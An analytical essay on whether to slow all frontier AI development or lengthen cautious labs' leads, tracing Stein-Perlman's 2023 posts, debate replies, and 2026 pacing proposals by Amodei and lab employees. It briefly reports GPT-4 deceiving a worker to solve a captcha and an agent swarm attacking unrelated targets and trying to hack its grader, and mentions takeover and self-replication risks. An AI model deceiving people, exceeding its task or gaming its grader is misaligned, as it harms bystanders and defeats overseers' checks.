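# Slowing all frontier AI development or lengthening the lead of cautious labs

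## The April 2023 post and the difference between slowing everyone and slowing careful labs

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and the organisations that build them, mostly companies, are called labs. Some researchers fear that a future frontier system will escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. They also doubt that anyone will know how to prevent this by the time a lab can build such a system, so they want more time. One way to get it is to slow every lab down. Another is to keep the more careful labs well ahead of the rest, so that they can slow down when it matters most without a less careful lab overtaking them.

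Slowing all frontier AI development and lengthening the lead of cautious labs are overlapping aims, but a measure that serves the first can defeat the second. A slowdown is uniform if it affects every developer of dangerous AI equally, and differential if it affects some more than others. The value of a differential slowdown depends heavily on which developers it slows most. On 17 April 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman published "Slowing AI: Foundations", a long LessWrong post that tried to list everything relevant to the choice.

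### Grace's essay and the first objection

The argument he joined was four months old. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had worked for a decade and a half on designing a safe superintelligence and had barely considered slowing the dangerous kind. Her definition of slowing included a general fall in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to less risky work, and a halt to some categories of work until someone can show they are safe. She argued that such restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed half a million people a year. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, with no explicit agreement among them. She thought the first-pass answer to "should we try to slow some AI research?" should be "probably".

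The blogger Scott Alexander made the simplest form of the objection, which Grace summarised. He argued that a campaign by people worried about safety will mostly slow the United States, and within it the companies friendliest to the campaigners, so that "the reckless ones will get there first". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave an example of a related problem in comments on a draft of the essay. If campaigners win public support for limits on computing power at companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most of what people can do), the limits might bind the companies that have AGI safety teams and miss the ones that scoff at the idea of AGI and say they only make powerful tools.

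Shah's second worry was an overhang. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) that appears afterwards would have more hardware and better methods available, and could take over more easily. This worry would apply even if every lab slowed equally.

Grace answered the fear of losing a race by arguing that AI may not be an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, a player spends one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. But if any building also carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own, ten units each, building alone has an expected return of −1, compared with 0 if both abstain. If the other player builds, the expected return is −6 for building and −10 for abstaining. Each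 player should therefore do what it expects the other to do.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI lab Anthropic but was writing for himself, later made the same point with two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other one does, and 10% if neither rushes. There is a case for rushing if the other country is rushing. But if it is willing to wait, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and a somewhat better share of the future may well not be worth that.

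Grace also built a spreadsheet in which two labs divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one of its settings, the careful lab should put everything into safety, even though the rival is then certain to win. The rival puts everything into capabilities and has somewhat worse judgement, while unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. These assumptions seem to favour racing, but safety is the better choice because half of the careful lab's safety work also protects the rival's system. This spillover matters, but the result depends on the 50% figure, and a rival that ignores other people's safety research would benefit from much less than half. Grace called the models flawed and concluded from them only that the right speed is not obvious.

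These models weaken the case for racing automatically, but they do less to address the worry about which labs would slow down. As Carlsmith points out, a developer who does not believe in the risk will rush whatever the others do, and would not want a general slowdown. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would lead to a decent slowdown, but the leaders easiest to convince are probably the careful ones.

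### Two labs and six schedules

An invented example shows the difference between the kinds of slowing. An AI system is critical if it could cause an existential catastrophe when misaligned, or decisively prevent one when aligned. A lab's lead is how much sooner it would reach a given capability than the next lab. In the example, two labs work at equal speed. The cautious lab is 24 months of work away from a critical system and its less careful rival is 30 months away, so the cautious lab's lead is 6 months.

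| What happens | Cautious lab finishes | Rival finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Both stop for 6 months | month 30 | month 36 | 6 months |
| Both work at half speed | month 48 | month 60 | 12 months |
| Only the cautious lab stops for 6 months | month 30 | month 30 | none |
| Only the rival stops for 6 months | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
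| Neither may pass a capability ceiling until month 18 | month 30 | month 30 | none |

In the last row, the ceiling sits at the halfway point of the cautious lab's remaining work. That lab reaches it at month 12 and has to wait. The rival is still below the ceiling, so it can keep working, and it reaches the ceiling at month 18, just as the authorities lift it. Both labs now have 12 months of work left. Although the rule was identical for both labs, it had the same effect as if the cautious lab had stopped alone. Had the authorities lifted the ceiling at month 15, the cautious lab would have lost 3 months of its lead, because the lead shrinks by a month for each month the lab waits, until the rival catches up.

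The ceiling and the joint six-month stop both delay the first critical system from month 24 to month 30. The cautious lab still has a 6-month lead after the joint stop but none after the ceiling, so a rule that applies equally to every lab on paper can still affect them differently.

The half-speed row combines a slowdown with a longer lead, but the lead doubles only because the rival keeps working at half speed after the cautious lab has finished. If the restriction ended at month 48, the rival would have 6 months of full-speed work left, and the lead would again be 6 months.

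### The first four variables

Stein-Perlman's post lists 22 variables that affect whether a way of slowing AI is good or bad, a list he calls "essentially exhaustive", and then offers some analytic frames for considering them together. In *Slowing AI*, his introduction to the series, he writes that slowing AI "is not monolithic" and that some ways of doing it should turn out bad and others great. He also describes the true goal there as slowing AI plus several other things, including extending the period just before the end and slowing risky work in particular. He gave verdicts on seven specific kinds of slowdown only in September 2023. Most of the argument about careful labs is in the post's first four variables.

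He begins with speed, arguing that slower progress toward dangerous AI is better, other things equal. Grace had given the main reasons. An extra year allows more safety research and policy work. Relations between countries change, and a government that will not cooperate today may do so later. Public opinion can turn in weeks, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, so one year of delay may win support for another. She also pointed out that a year is eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny part has to go to something useful. His next three variables are ways in which other things may not be equal.

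Extra time is more useful shortly before labs deploy critical systems, a period Stein-Perlman calls "crunch time", than it is now. Researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous models look like. They may also have a clearer view of strategy and better opportunities for policy. In the example, the cautious lab could stop for six months today, or it could stop at month 18 with six months of work to go. Either way it finishes at month 30 with no lead left, but if it stops at month 18, its safety team has a nearly critical system to examine during the pause. Grace had listed a version of this among the arguments against slowing right away, saying that a lab that can slow only by a limited amount may do better to keep its "slowing budget" for later. She found the argument plausible but thought it could plausibly be wrong.

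Slowing down while followers do not is usually called "burning a lead", because the lab can't use that time later. The argument for saving the lead assumes that a lab can tell when crunch time has come and will then stop. A lab that misjudges the moment, or is unwilling to give up the revenue, gains nothing from having saved its lead.

The third variable is a warning against slowing the safer labs. In this debate, a cautious lab is one more likely than its rivals to slow down near dangerous capabilities, deploy carefully and pay the alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance given up to make a particular model safe. It can still cause a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it through research, and EA Forum's *Alignment tax* divides paying into persuading single actors to pay and helping groups to pay together. This division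 resembles the one between lengthening leads and slowing everyone. If making a model safe takes four extra months, a lab with a six-month lead can do the work and still arrive first, while a lab with a two-month lead has to choose between doing the work and winning. Under a slowdown that holds everyone back, even the second lab can do the work.

A longer lead does not always help. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes a worst case in which aligning a system removes all of its performance, so no lead is long enough. Grace similarly argues that having the right people win is futile if they have no method good enough to keep their own system from killing everyone.

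Stein-Perlman also prefers Western labs to Chinese ones in the lead, which assumes that Western labs would use a lead well. Friends who argued with Grace gave the usual reasons for this preference: the other side may not use existing safety research, may have worse values, and may be more foolish about which values it makes permanent. Grace doubted the argument about values because she thought people anywhere with a vast aligned intelligence to help them would probably have a similar chance of a good future. She also argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its labs, China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown. That would require a Chinese government that sees the danger and someone who can talk to it.

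The fourth variable, multipolarity, here means the number of labs near the frontier and how small the leads between them are. Stein-Perlman warns against increasing it. A lab that is a year ahead of everyone else can decide on its own to wait, but if six labs are a month apart, all six have to agree, each has reason to suspect the others, and the least careful sets the pace. Multipolarity therefore increases as leads shrink, and Stein-Perlman later treated increasing it as equivalent to using up the leaders' lead time.

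On his account, even uniform slowing could do harm. The number of frontier labs may grow with time, so if critical systems arrive later, more labs may be competing when they do. The labs now in front may also lose their place to less careful ones. The two-lab table leaves this out because it has no new entrants. In the table, a joint stop keeps the lead at six months, but in reality a six-month delay also gives a newcomer time to raise money, hire people and buy chips. The size of the effect depends on whether entry is getting easier or harder, which can't be worked out from the leads alone. But a careful leader is worth less to the world in a long slowdown if nothing protects its position.

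### A temporary cap on computing power

The post illustrates the danger with a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Stein-Perlman supposes that the largest training runs would grow tenfold a year by default, but a government limits the growth to twofold a year and later lifts the restriction. If the restriction lasted two years, for example, the largest runs would have grown 4-fold instead of 100-fold, and labs with the chips and money could try to make up the missing factor of 25 at once. Several years of progress might then happen quickly, quite possibly during crunch time.

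The compute overhang is the amount by which labs could quickly increase training compute if they chose to or were allowed to. Stein-Perlman had warned a month earlier, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, that researchers used the phrase in several incompatible senses. His sense concerns the next training run, while Shah's concerns the world in which a dangerous AI would appear. A policy could reduce one kind of overhang without affecting the other.

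Stein-Perlman returned to the illustration in September 2023, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, and gave two necessary conditions for the rush. First, labs must evade the restriction or the government must reverse it suddenly. Second, progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the restriction. The first condition isn't met if a cap rises gradually or is replaced by safety tests for large runs. On the second, he thought progress could catch up partly but not fully. A very large training run goes better for a lab that did a run a tenth of the size the year before, and an industry that was held back has also missed the revenue, investment and AI research tools that the skipped models would have brought.

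History gives some reason to doubt that AI progress would catch up rapidly after a pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally caused pause followed by rapid catch-up. The nearest match was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and rose sharply in 1963, once private buyers could get jet engines, but still fell short of the old trend. AI Impacts suggested that governments seldom repeal restrictions completely, that investors and talent leave during a pause, and that chip-makers have less reason to improve chips when their customers may not use them. This evidence doesn't rule out rapid catch-up in AI, because no other technology in the collection is much like AI, where the largest firms can buy an enormous amount of hardware quickly.

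An overhang and a lost lead are easy to confuse because the same cap can produce both. In the invented example, the ceiling erased the cautious lab's lead without creating an overhang, since both labs went back to work at their ordinary speed. With full catch-up, the cautious lab would instead jump to where it would have been when the ceiling lifts at month 18, with six months of work left, and finish at month 24. It would regain its lead, but the world would have gained no time. So evidence against catch-up, such as the search through old technologies, is reassuring about sudden jumps but worrying for leads, because without catch-up the leading lab loses more by waiting.

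The April post leaves open to what extent a temporary ceiling would hit the leaders hardest. A ceiling on the size of training runs binds the lab with the largest runs first, which is a reason to expect something like the invented case. But a leader loses less than the table suggests if it also has better algorithms, or if it spends the wait on safety work it would have had to do anyway.

### Speeding up, and trusting the leaders

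Despite his warnings about safer labs, Stein-Perlman does not advise helping them go faster, and in a footnote he calls speeding up now generally net-negative. The example shows one reason. If the cautious lab sped up enough to finish at month 18, its lead would grow to 12 months, as it does when only the rival stops. But the first critical system would be ready six months earlier, and the lab would have to use half of its new lead waiting to get back to the original date. If the rival responded by copying its methods or raising more money, the lead would shrink again without restoring the lost months.

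Preferring the leading labs to those behind them also requires a judgement about the people who run them. Stein-Perlman wrote that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "seem pretty reasonable", an impression formed in early 2023, before any of them had faced a decision to give up a lead. If the leading labs are no more careful than the rest, the third variable no longer matters for them, and a rule that takes away their lead does harm only through crowding at the frontier.

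In the comments under the post, he guessed that the United States could gain a year of delay by acting alone. A national rule could apply equally to all American labs and leave their order unchanged. Between countries, however, it would be the case in which only the leader stops. If foreign labs kept working, the American labs' lead over them would shrink by a year, and the United States could not use that year of lead again later.

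## September 2023 verdicts on seven kinds of slowdown, and the replies

In March 2023 about 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That September the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held an AI Pause Debate Week. Stein-Perlman's contribution, "How to think about slowing AI", was much shorter and blunter than his April post. He cut the 22 variables to four and used those four to judge seven scenarios.

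He wanted more time before any lab deploys a critical system, and especially a longer crunch time. He also cared about how safe the labs that build critical systems are, which improves if labs become safer or if something holds the unsafe ones back. Finally, he cared about how likely the labs are to coordinate rather than race. He expected more coordination if the leading labs are few, trust one another and are all in one country, where a single law can bind them.

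| Kind of slowdown | Verdict | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform slowing of all dangerous AI | Great | Critical systems come later and crunch time is longer, with negligible downside |
| All leading labs slow together in crunch time | Great | The delay comes when time is worth most |
| Strong global treaty | Great | It stops unsafe work everywhere, but if it collapses, progress may be faster and spread over more labs and countries |
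| Strong US regulation | Good | It stops unsafe work in one jurisdiction, but could do net harm if labs elsewhere take over the frontier |
| One careful leading lab slows alone now | Bad | It gains a slight delay and loses its place at the frontier, so it can't slow things down later |
| All leading labs slow together now | Bad | They burn the lead that would let them slow down later |
| US moratorium now | Bad | A short one gains little time and adds competitors; under a long one, foreign labs eventually pass the American ones |

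In all three bad scenarios, someone who isn't slowing down gets closer to the front. Stein-Perlman called the uniform slowdown "magic" and deliberately did not consider which scenarios anyone could bring about. He also assumed that powerful AI will arrive eventually, and that making it safe is hard enough for small changes in the four variables to matter a great deal. He noted that faster progress could be better if some other danger threatened to arrive first.

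### Why the same agreement is great late and bad early

Suppose three leading labs are 36 months of work away from a critical system, and less careful outsiders are 48 months away. Crunch time is the last six months of work. The leaders can stop for 12 months in total before the outsiders catch up.

If the leaders stop immediately, the outsiders reach the leaders' present level at month 12. Everyone then has 36 months of work left and finishes at month 48. Crunch time runs from month 42 to month 48, and a leader that stops again during those months will be behind the outsiders when it restarts.

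If the leaders work until month 30 and stop then, they also finish at month 48. But they can study a nearly critical system from month 30 onwards, so crunch time lasts 18 months instead of six. No outsider catches up during the first 12 of those months. Stein-Perlman advised labs in this position to wait until the risk of inaction is as great as the risk of action, and then deploy. In the example, the risk of waiting rises as month 42 approaches, because the outsiders are about to catch up.

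This shows that stopping early is worse than stopping late, but calling it bad is a stronger claim. Without any stop, the first critical system would have arrived at month 36, so the early stop delays it by a year but leaves the outsiders level with the leaders at the end. That is a poor trade if the leaders would otherwise have used their lead for safety. If they would have raced ahead to month 36 regardless, the early stop didn't replace a later one, and the extra year may well be worth having. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, makes a similar distinction about the rush that might follow a pause. Some people argue that the rush would make a pause harmful, others only that it would make a pause less helpful than it looks. The first claim needs a further argument, and so does the verdict that it is bad for leading labs to slow down now.

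Stein-Perlman made part of that argument in a companion post, "Stopping dangerous AI: Ideal lab behavior", which he labelled an unfinished draft. He imagined a single critical deployment and argued that whether it goes well depends on the amount and quality of alignment research done by then, plus the alignment tax the lab accepts on that model. How much slowing happens near the end depends on "safety-conscious lead time" combined with coordination among the leading labs.

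The two have to be combined because labs in a leading group may be very close to each other. Suppose the first of the three leaders is only one month ahead of the other two. Alone, it can wait a month before one of them passes it. If all three agree to wait, they can use the 12 months that separate the group from the outsiders. Coordination doesn't create that lead, so if the outsiders were only a month behind, the agreement would give the three only one month.

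This was a practical concern in late 2023. In another exchange about a pause, Stein-Perlman said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had, and would keep, a "small lead" over Meta, Inflection and others. An early stop can use up all of a small lead. A small lead also limits what the leading labs can do later, however well they coordinate.

So he wanted labs to prepare. They could commit in advance to slow down and not compete near the end, find ways to let rivals verify particular facts about their work without revealing everything, and agree to share the benefits of powerful AI so that coming second would matter less. He saw OpenAI's "stop-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first and to help it instead, as a first step. Labs could protect their lead without going any faster by publishing less and improving their security. They could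 also stop releasing models while still developing them. As AI Impacts pointed out, a lab that only stops deployment still learns how to build more powerful models, and safety researchers can study the unreleased ones if the lab shares them. Stopping only deployment therefore preserves the lead but does little to delay a critical system.

### American rules and the American lead

Stein-Perlman used "strong US regulation" mainly to mean government oversight of large training runs. The government would cap training compute, or test models for danger during training and halt the run if a model failed, until the lab could make it safe. He rated this below a treaty because foreign labs could overtake American ones. That could happen if few countries joined the United States, if labs moved abroad, or if export controls failed to keep chips out of other countries. It is more likely if dangerous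 AI is a long way off, because foreign labs would have more time to catch up.

He thought a moratorium was worse. Unless strong rules followed it, a short one would delay dangerous AI only slightly, and progress would then be faster for a while, when AI was stronger and time more valuable. More labs would be near the frontier, especially outside the United States, and they would be less careful on average. A longer moratorium would gain more time but would eventually leave the frontier to labs it didn't cover.

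Greg Colbourn, a supporter of a pause, replied that a moratorium could set a precedent for an international treaty, and that the United States was probably at least a year or two ahead of the rest of the world. Stein-Perlman agreed that domestic policy can lead to international law and that this should count. His verdict already made an exception for a short moratorium followed by strong rules, so the two mostly disagreed about how likely such rules were. Colbourn's point makes the verdict on a moratorium less certain, but to overturn it he would have needed to show that other countries would follow before the United States lost the lead he thought it had.

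On 10 September, shortly before the debate week, Stein-Perlman had discussed the American case separately in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*. He argued that the harm a regulation does to the American lead depends on how much it slows American labs relative to foreign ones, and on how bad it is for foreign labs to gain ground. He used "China" to mean any foreign state, so a lab that moved to Canada to escape American rules would count as Chinese. He thought China was very unlikely to adopt such rules voluntarily, and that leading American labs were a lot safer than leading Chinese ones. He gave less weight to which country ends up controlling powerful AI.

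Many safety measures don't raise the problem. A government can collect reports of incidents and of large training runs, or clarify when a lab is liable for harm, without slowing anyone much. A rule that requires only what the leading labs already do doesn't slow them. It adds little to their safety, but it holds less cautious labs to the same standard and keeps the leaders from becoming much less safe. Other measures mainly slow foreign labs. Export controls deny them chips, while better defences against theft and limits on publishing research or releasing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) deny them the results of American work. He wanted the government to take both kinds of measure.

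He guessed that it should avoid slowing the leading labs much. He would change his mind if he learned that foreign labs were further behind, or the leading labs less safe relative to the others, than he believed. American labs can lose some time without losing the lead if foreign labs are far behind, and the lead matters little if the leading labs are hardly safer than their rivals.

This guess is hard to reconcile with his calling strong US regulation "good" in the same month. Both can be right if the regulation delays the leaders by less than their lead, or if export controls keep foreign labs from using the delay. In a later exchange he was harsher, saying a slowdown is likely to be net-negative if it isn't global, ends too early or falls mainly on leading labs. Strong US regulation could easily fit that description, so "good" is best read as describing regulation that works as he intended.

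The details of a rule can reduce the damage to the leading labs. Lukas Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, noted that under some compute caps these labs could keep using models they had trained before the cap, which no rival could legally match for a few years. Regulators could also allow larger training runs by labs that have good security and pass safety tests. He added that a leading lab that failed such tests shouldn't be going fast anyway.

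### Whether anyone would recognise crunch time

One commenter asked whether anybody had criteria for crunch time that the world had not yet met but very likely would meet before dangerous systems appeared. Colbourn thought crunch time had already begun, "doubly so post GPT-4", and asked which signs Stein-Perlman was still waiting for.

Stein-Perlman had written that he expected to see crunch time coming about a year ahead, by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous capabilities. He told Colbourn that he meant a period shortly before critical systems in which alignment research is much more productive, and that it didn't seem to have arrived. His reply defined the term but gave no criteria for recognising the period. One way to supply them is a conditional pause, in which regulators choose a dangerous capability in advance, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers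 and keep running, and labs must stop when a model comes close to it. People can still dispute the choice of test, but they don't have to rely on instinct to recognise the moment.

In May 2023, Gloor had already compared Stein-Perlman's description of crunch time with the present and found that much of it fit. Policymakers had become receptive after ChatGPT, and that might not last. Some researchers could already describe a specific route from GPT-4 to AI that would transform the world. GPT-4 had deceived a human worker into solving a captcha for it, and he thought more complex plans were only a few gradual improvements away. He also argued that slowing too late is irrecoverable, whereas slowing too early might still be fine.

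Events since then count against the claim that 2023 was already crunch time in Stein-Perlman's sense. Colbourn thought there was a non-zero chance that the next generation of models would be critical, but several generations have followed GPT-4 without an existential catastrophe. A full stop in 2023 would probably have used up the leaders' small advantage long before now. There are stronger signs of crunch time now. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in 2026 saying that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

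If crunch time has begun, "all leading labs slow together now" is the scenario that Stein-Perlman called great. The objection doesn't refute his reasoning about timing, but it can reverse his verdict on slowing at any particular date. Uncertainty about when crunch time begins is also a reason to stop somewhat before the last moment. Gloor added that better algorithms keep arriving even under a perfect cap on compute, so nobody can hold the world in crunch time indefinitely. To gain more time, labs have to start slowing before the danger is obvious. In the example with three leaders, that might justify stopping at month 24 instead of month 30, but hardly at month 0.

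### How much more a late month is worth

Colbourn also doubted that alignment research would become much more productive near the end, or at least productive enough to reduce the relative risk. He said researchers trying to understand the inner workings of AI models were still studying systems the size of GPT-2 or smaller, and labs should build nothing more advanced until that work had succeeded on the models they already had. Another commenter accepted that new models might teach researchers something but doubted that AI could help with the hardest parts of alignment. To delegate such work safely, people need to know which assistants are competent and well-intentioned, and judging that takes the expertise they hoped to get from the assistants.

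Gloor agreed about delegation. He expected AI to speed up the parts of research that are easy to automate but make no progress on the core problem. He conceded, though, that GPT-3 had made alignment research noticeably more useful, and he guessed that most researchers in the field expected more capable models to help again but disagreed about how much.

If a month of research is equally useful in any year, as the critics claim, the case for waiting loses one of its two arguments but keeps the other, the alignment tax. A lab can't spend four months making a particular model safe before that model exists. If it has already used up its lead, it must either skip that work or do it while less careful labs overtake it. The objection would overturn the verdict only if the extra months made no difference to the model's safety, either because alignment turned out to be easy or because nobody had a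 method worth applying.

### A lab that stops alone

Stein-Perlman expected a careful lab that stopped now to become irrelevant. One commenter called this a very simplistic model because it left out politics. When Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began warning publicly about its dangers, the direct effect on research was probably negligible, but many researchers and governments started to take the danger seriously. A leading lab that shut itself down would make a similar argument, and would give up a great deal to make it. It would also answer a common objection to companies like Anthropic, that if AI is so dangerous they shouldn't be building it.

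The same commenter doubted that others would simply carry on if the leading labs stopped. Few people had believed in scaling up language models before OpenAI invested heavily in it, and without OpenAI it might not have been tried for years. Leading labs also train people to run huge clusters of chips, give manufacturers a reason to build for them, and attract talent and enthusiasm to the field, all of which could weaken if the labs stopped.

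In reply, Stein-Perlman agreed that the political effects seemed complicated and that progress isn't inevitable. He said a lab could limit how much its work helped others by not publishing it, though ideas leak to some extent. But he thought language models now looked so promising that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all disappeared, the field would be set back "a year or two" and other labs would take their place.

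The reply covers the followers better than the politics. In 2023 investors and rival companies had already seen what language models could do, so they no longer needed OpenAI to prove it. Followers might still slow down without leaders to learn from, which would erode the lead more gradually. If the outsiders in the example worked at half speed while the leaders were stopped, a 12-month stop would shorten the lead by six months instead of 12. But the outsiders could start from everything the leaders had already published, so they might slow down only once they had nearly caught up.

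A setback of a year or two is also considerable. In April he had guessed that the United States could gain a single year by acting alone. If losing three labs would delay the field by one or two years, the verdict of "bad" has to depend on what the less careful successors would do afterwards, because the delay itself isn't trivial.

He had no real answer to the political argument, which fits none of the four variables except coordination. One lab's shutdown might persuade a government to restrain the rest, or it might persuade nobody and remove a careful lab from the frontier. The commenter claimed only that the case against a shutdown wasn't clear-cut, not that a shutdown would be useful. That seems right, so "bad" is a reasonable guess about a single lab that stops quietly, but a much weaker one about a lab that uses its stop to campaign for rules on everyone.

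### Getting to an agreement

David Manheim, who had commented on a draft of Stein-Perlman's post, objected that the scenarios described only end states, not who would act or how negotiations would go. He argued that in social and political systems, how people pursue a goal determines what they end up with. Stein-Perlman "totally" agreed that thinking about end states isn't enough, but called it a necessary first step that brings out real disagreements.

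Both are right, and the objection matters most for the treaty. Stein-Perlman's "great" describes a treaty with a good definition of dangerous AI and strong verification. A campaign for that treaty might produce a weak one, or one that collapses, which he feared would leave progress faster and more widely spread. His verdict gives people a reason to want the treaty, but they also need to estimate what their efforts will produce.

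In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) opposed a halt by a single company or country because it wouldn't be credible without assurances and would favour "the least responsible actors". He didn't support an immediate temporary pause either, because nobody could monitor it, let alone enforce it. He wanted every country to immediately pass a law, taking effect in 2025, that would ban the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. Meanwhile, governments would negotiate the body's powers and build up their ability to monitor AI.

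That plan separates when governments act from when labs slow down. Manheim pointed out that nuclear arms control talks between just two countries take years to start and three or four more to produce a treaty. Stein-Perlman expected about one year's warning of crunch time. If both are right, leading labs might be able to agree among themselves after the warning, but governments that waited for it would be too late. Carlsmith has since suggested that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, which could shorten the talks. But even willing governments would need inspectors, legal powers and a way to check on each other, and they can prepare all of these years ahead without reducing a careful lab's lead.

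## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to spend a lead or to slow together

The number of developers that have to cooperate in a slowdown depends on how long safety work takes. A careful lab can spend its own lead alone, and leading labs that agree to cooperate can spend their joint lead over the outsiders. If the work takes longer than that lead allows, the outsiders have to slow down too, and if they are in another country, its government probably has to agree. In 2026 many people inside and outside the labs wanted frontier development to slow down, but they disagreed about how much time was needed and who could provide it.

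### A request for tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence.

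In a one-sentence request, they asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of oversight that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. They feared that capabilities could start to improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and they wanted the tools to exist before anyone needed them. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* pointed out that they did not ask for an immediate pause.

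The signatories acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The same fear underlies Stein-Perlman's verdict on a careful lab that stops by itself. But the statement fits none of his seven scenarios, because it calls for the preparation that a joint slowdown or a treaty would require, not for anyone to slow down. It sets no date or trigger, so a lab's leaders could sign it and continue at full speed.

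Some people soon asked for more. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to work together until safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities. In the terms used in 2023, they wanted all the leading labs to slow together, which Stein-Perlman called great in crunch time and bad before it.

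### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that labs had to start improving their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

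He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the time. He said the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and labs used it to advance alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk. He was making Stein-Perlman's argument for saving time until crunch time, and adding that crunch time has more or less arrived.

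Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same sort of access as employees. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
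3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down by itself but gives rivals and governments a way to check a promise to slow. Stein-Perlman had wanted labs to prepare this. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and would match the commitment on evaluators. The second step corresponds to all leading labs slowing together in crunch time. The third could end in a strong global treaty or in something much weaker.

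Amodei used "pacing" to mean that training continues while labs take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have. He wrote that labs could coordinate pacing without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The commercial claim is plausible if every competitor slows equally, but the American lead would hold only if Chinese labs slowed by as much as American ones. Suppose American labs are eight months of work ahead of Chinese ones and work at half speed for a year. They would do six months of work while the Chinese labs did twelve, and the lead would fall to two months.

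His requests to Washington would help with this. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked it to bar sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres outside China. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In a paper on what 2028 might look like, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The plan would therefore slow American labs together while separately slowing Chinese labs, which would protect the lead that the American slowdown uses up.

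### A wait before new models build newer ones

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the lab, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Of the seven scenarios, this is closest to strong US regulation, which Stein-Perlman rated good provided foreign labs didn't take over the frontier.

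Under the speed limit, the most specific part, a lab with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

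Suppose unaided researchers would need 12 months to develop a lab's next model. The lab's current model makes research twice as fast, and its newest one would make it three times as fast. With the newest model, the lab would finish in four months. If it had to wait three months before using the newest model, it would do half the work in that time with the current one and the other half in two more months, finishing after five. The three-month wait would delay the next model by one month. If the newest model made research six times as fast, the lab would finish in four months instead of two, so the delay would be two months. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when AI is speeding up its own development the most.

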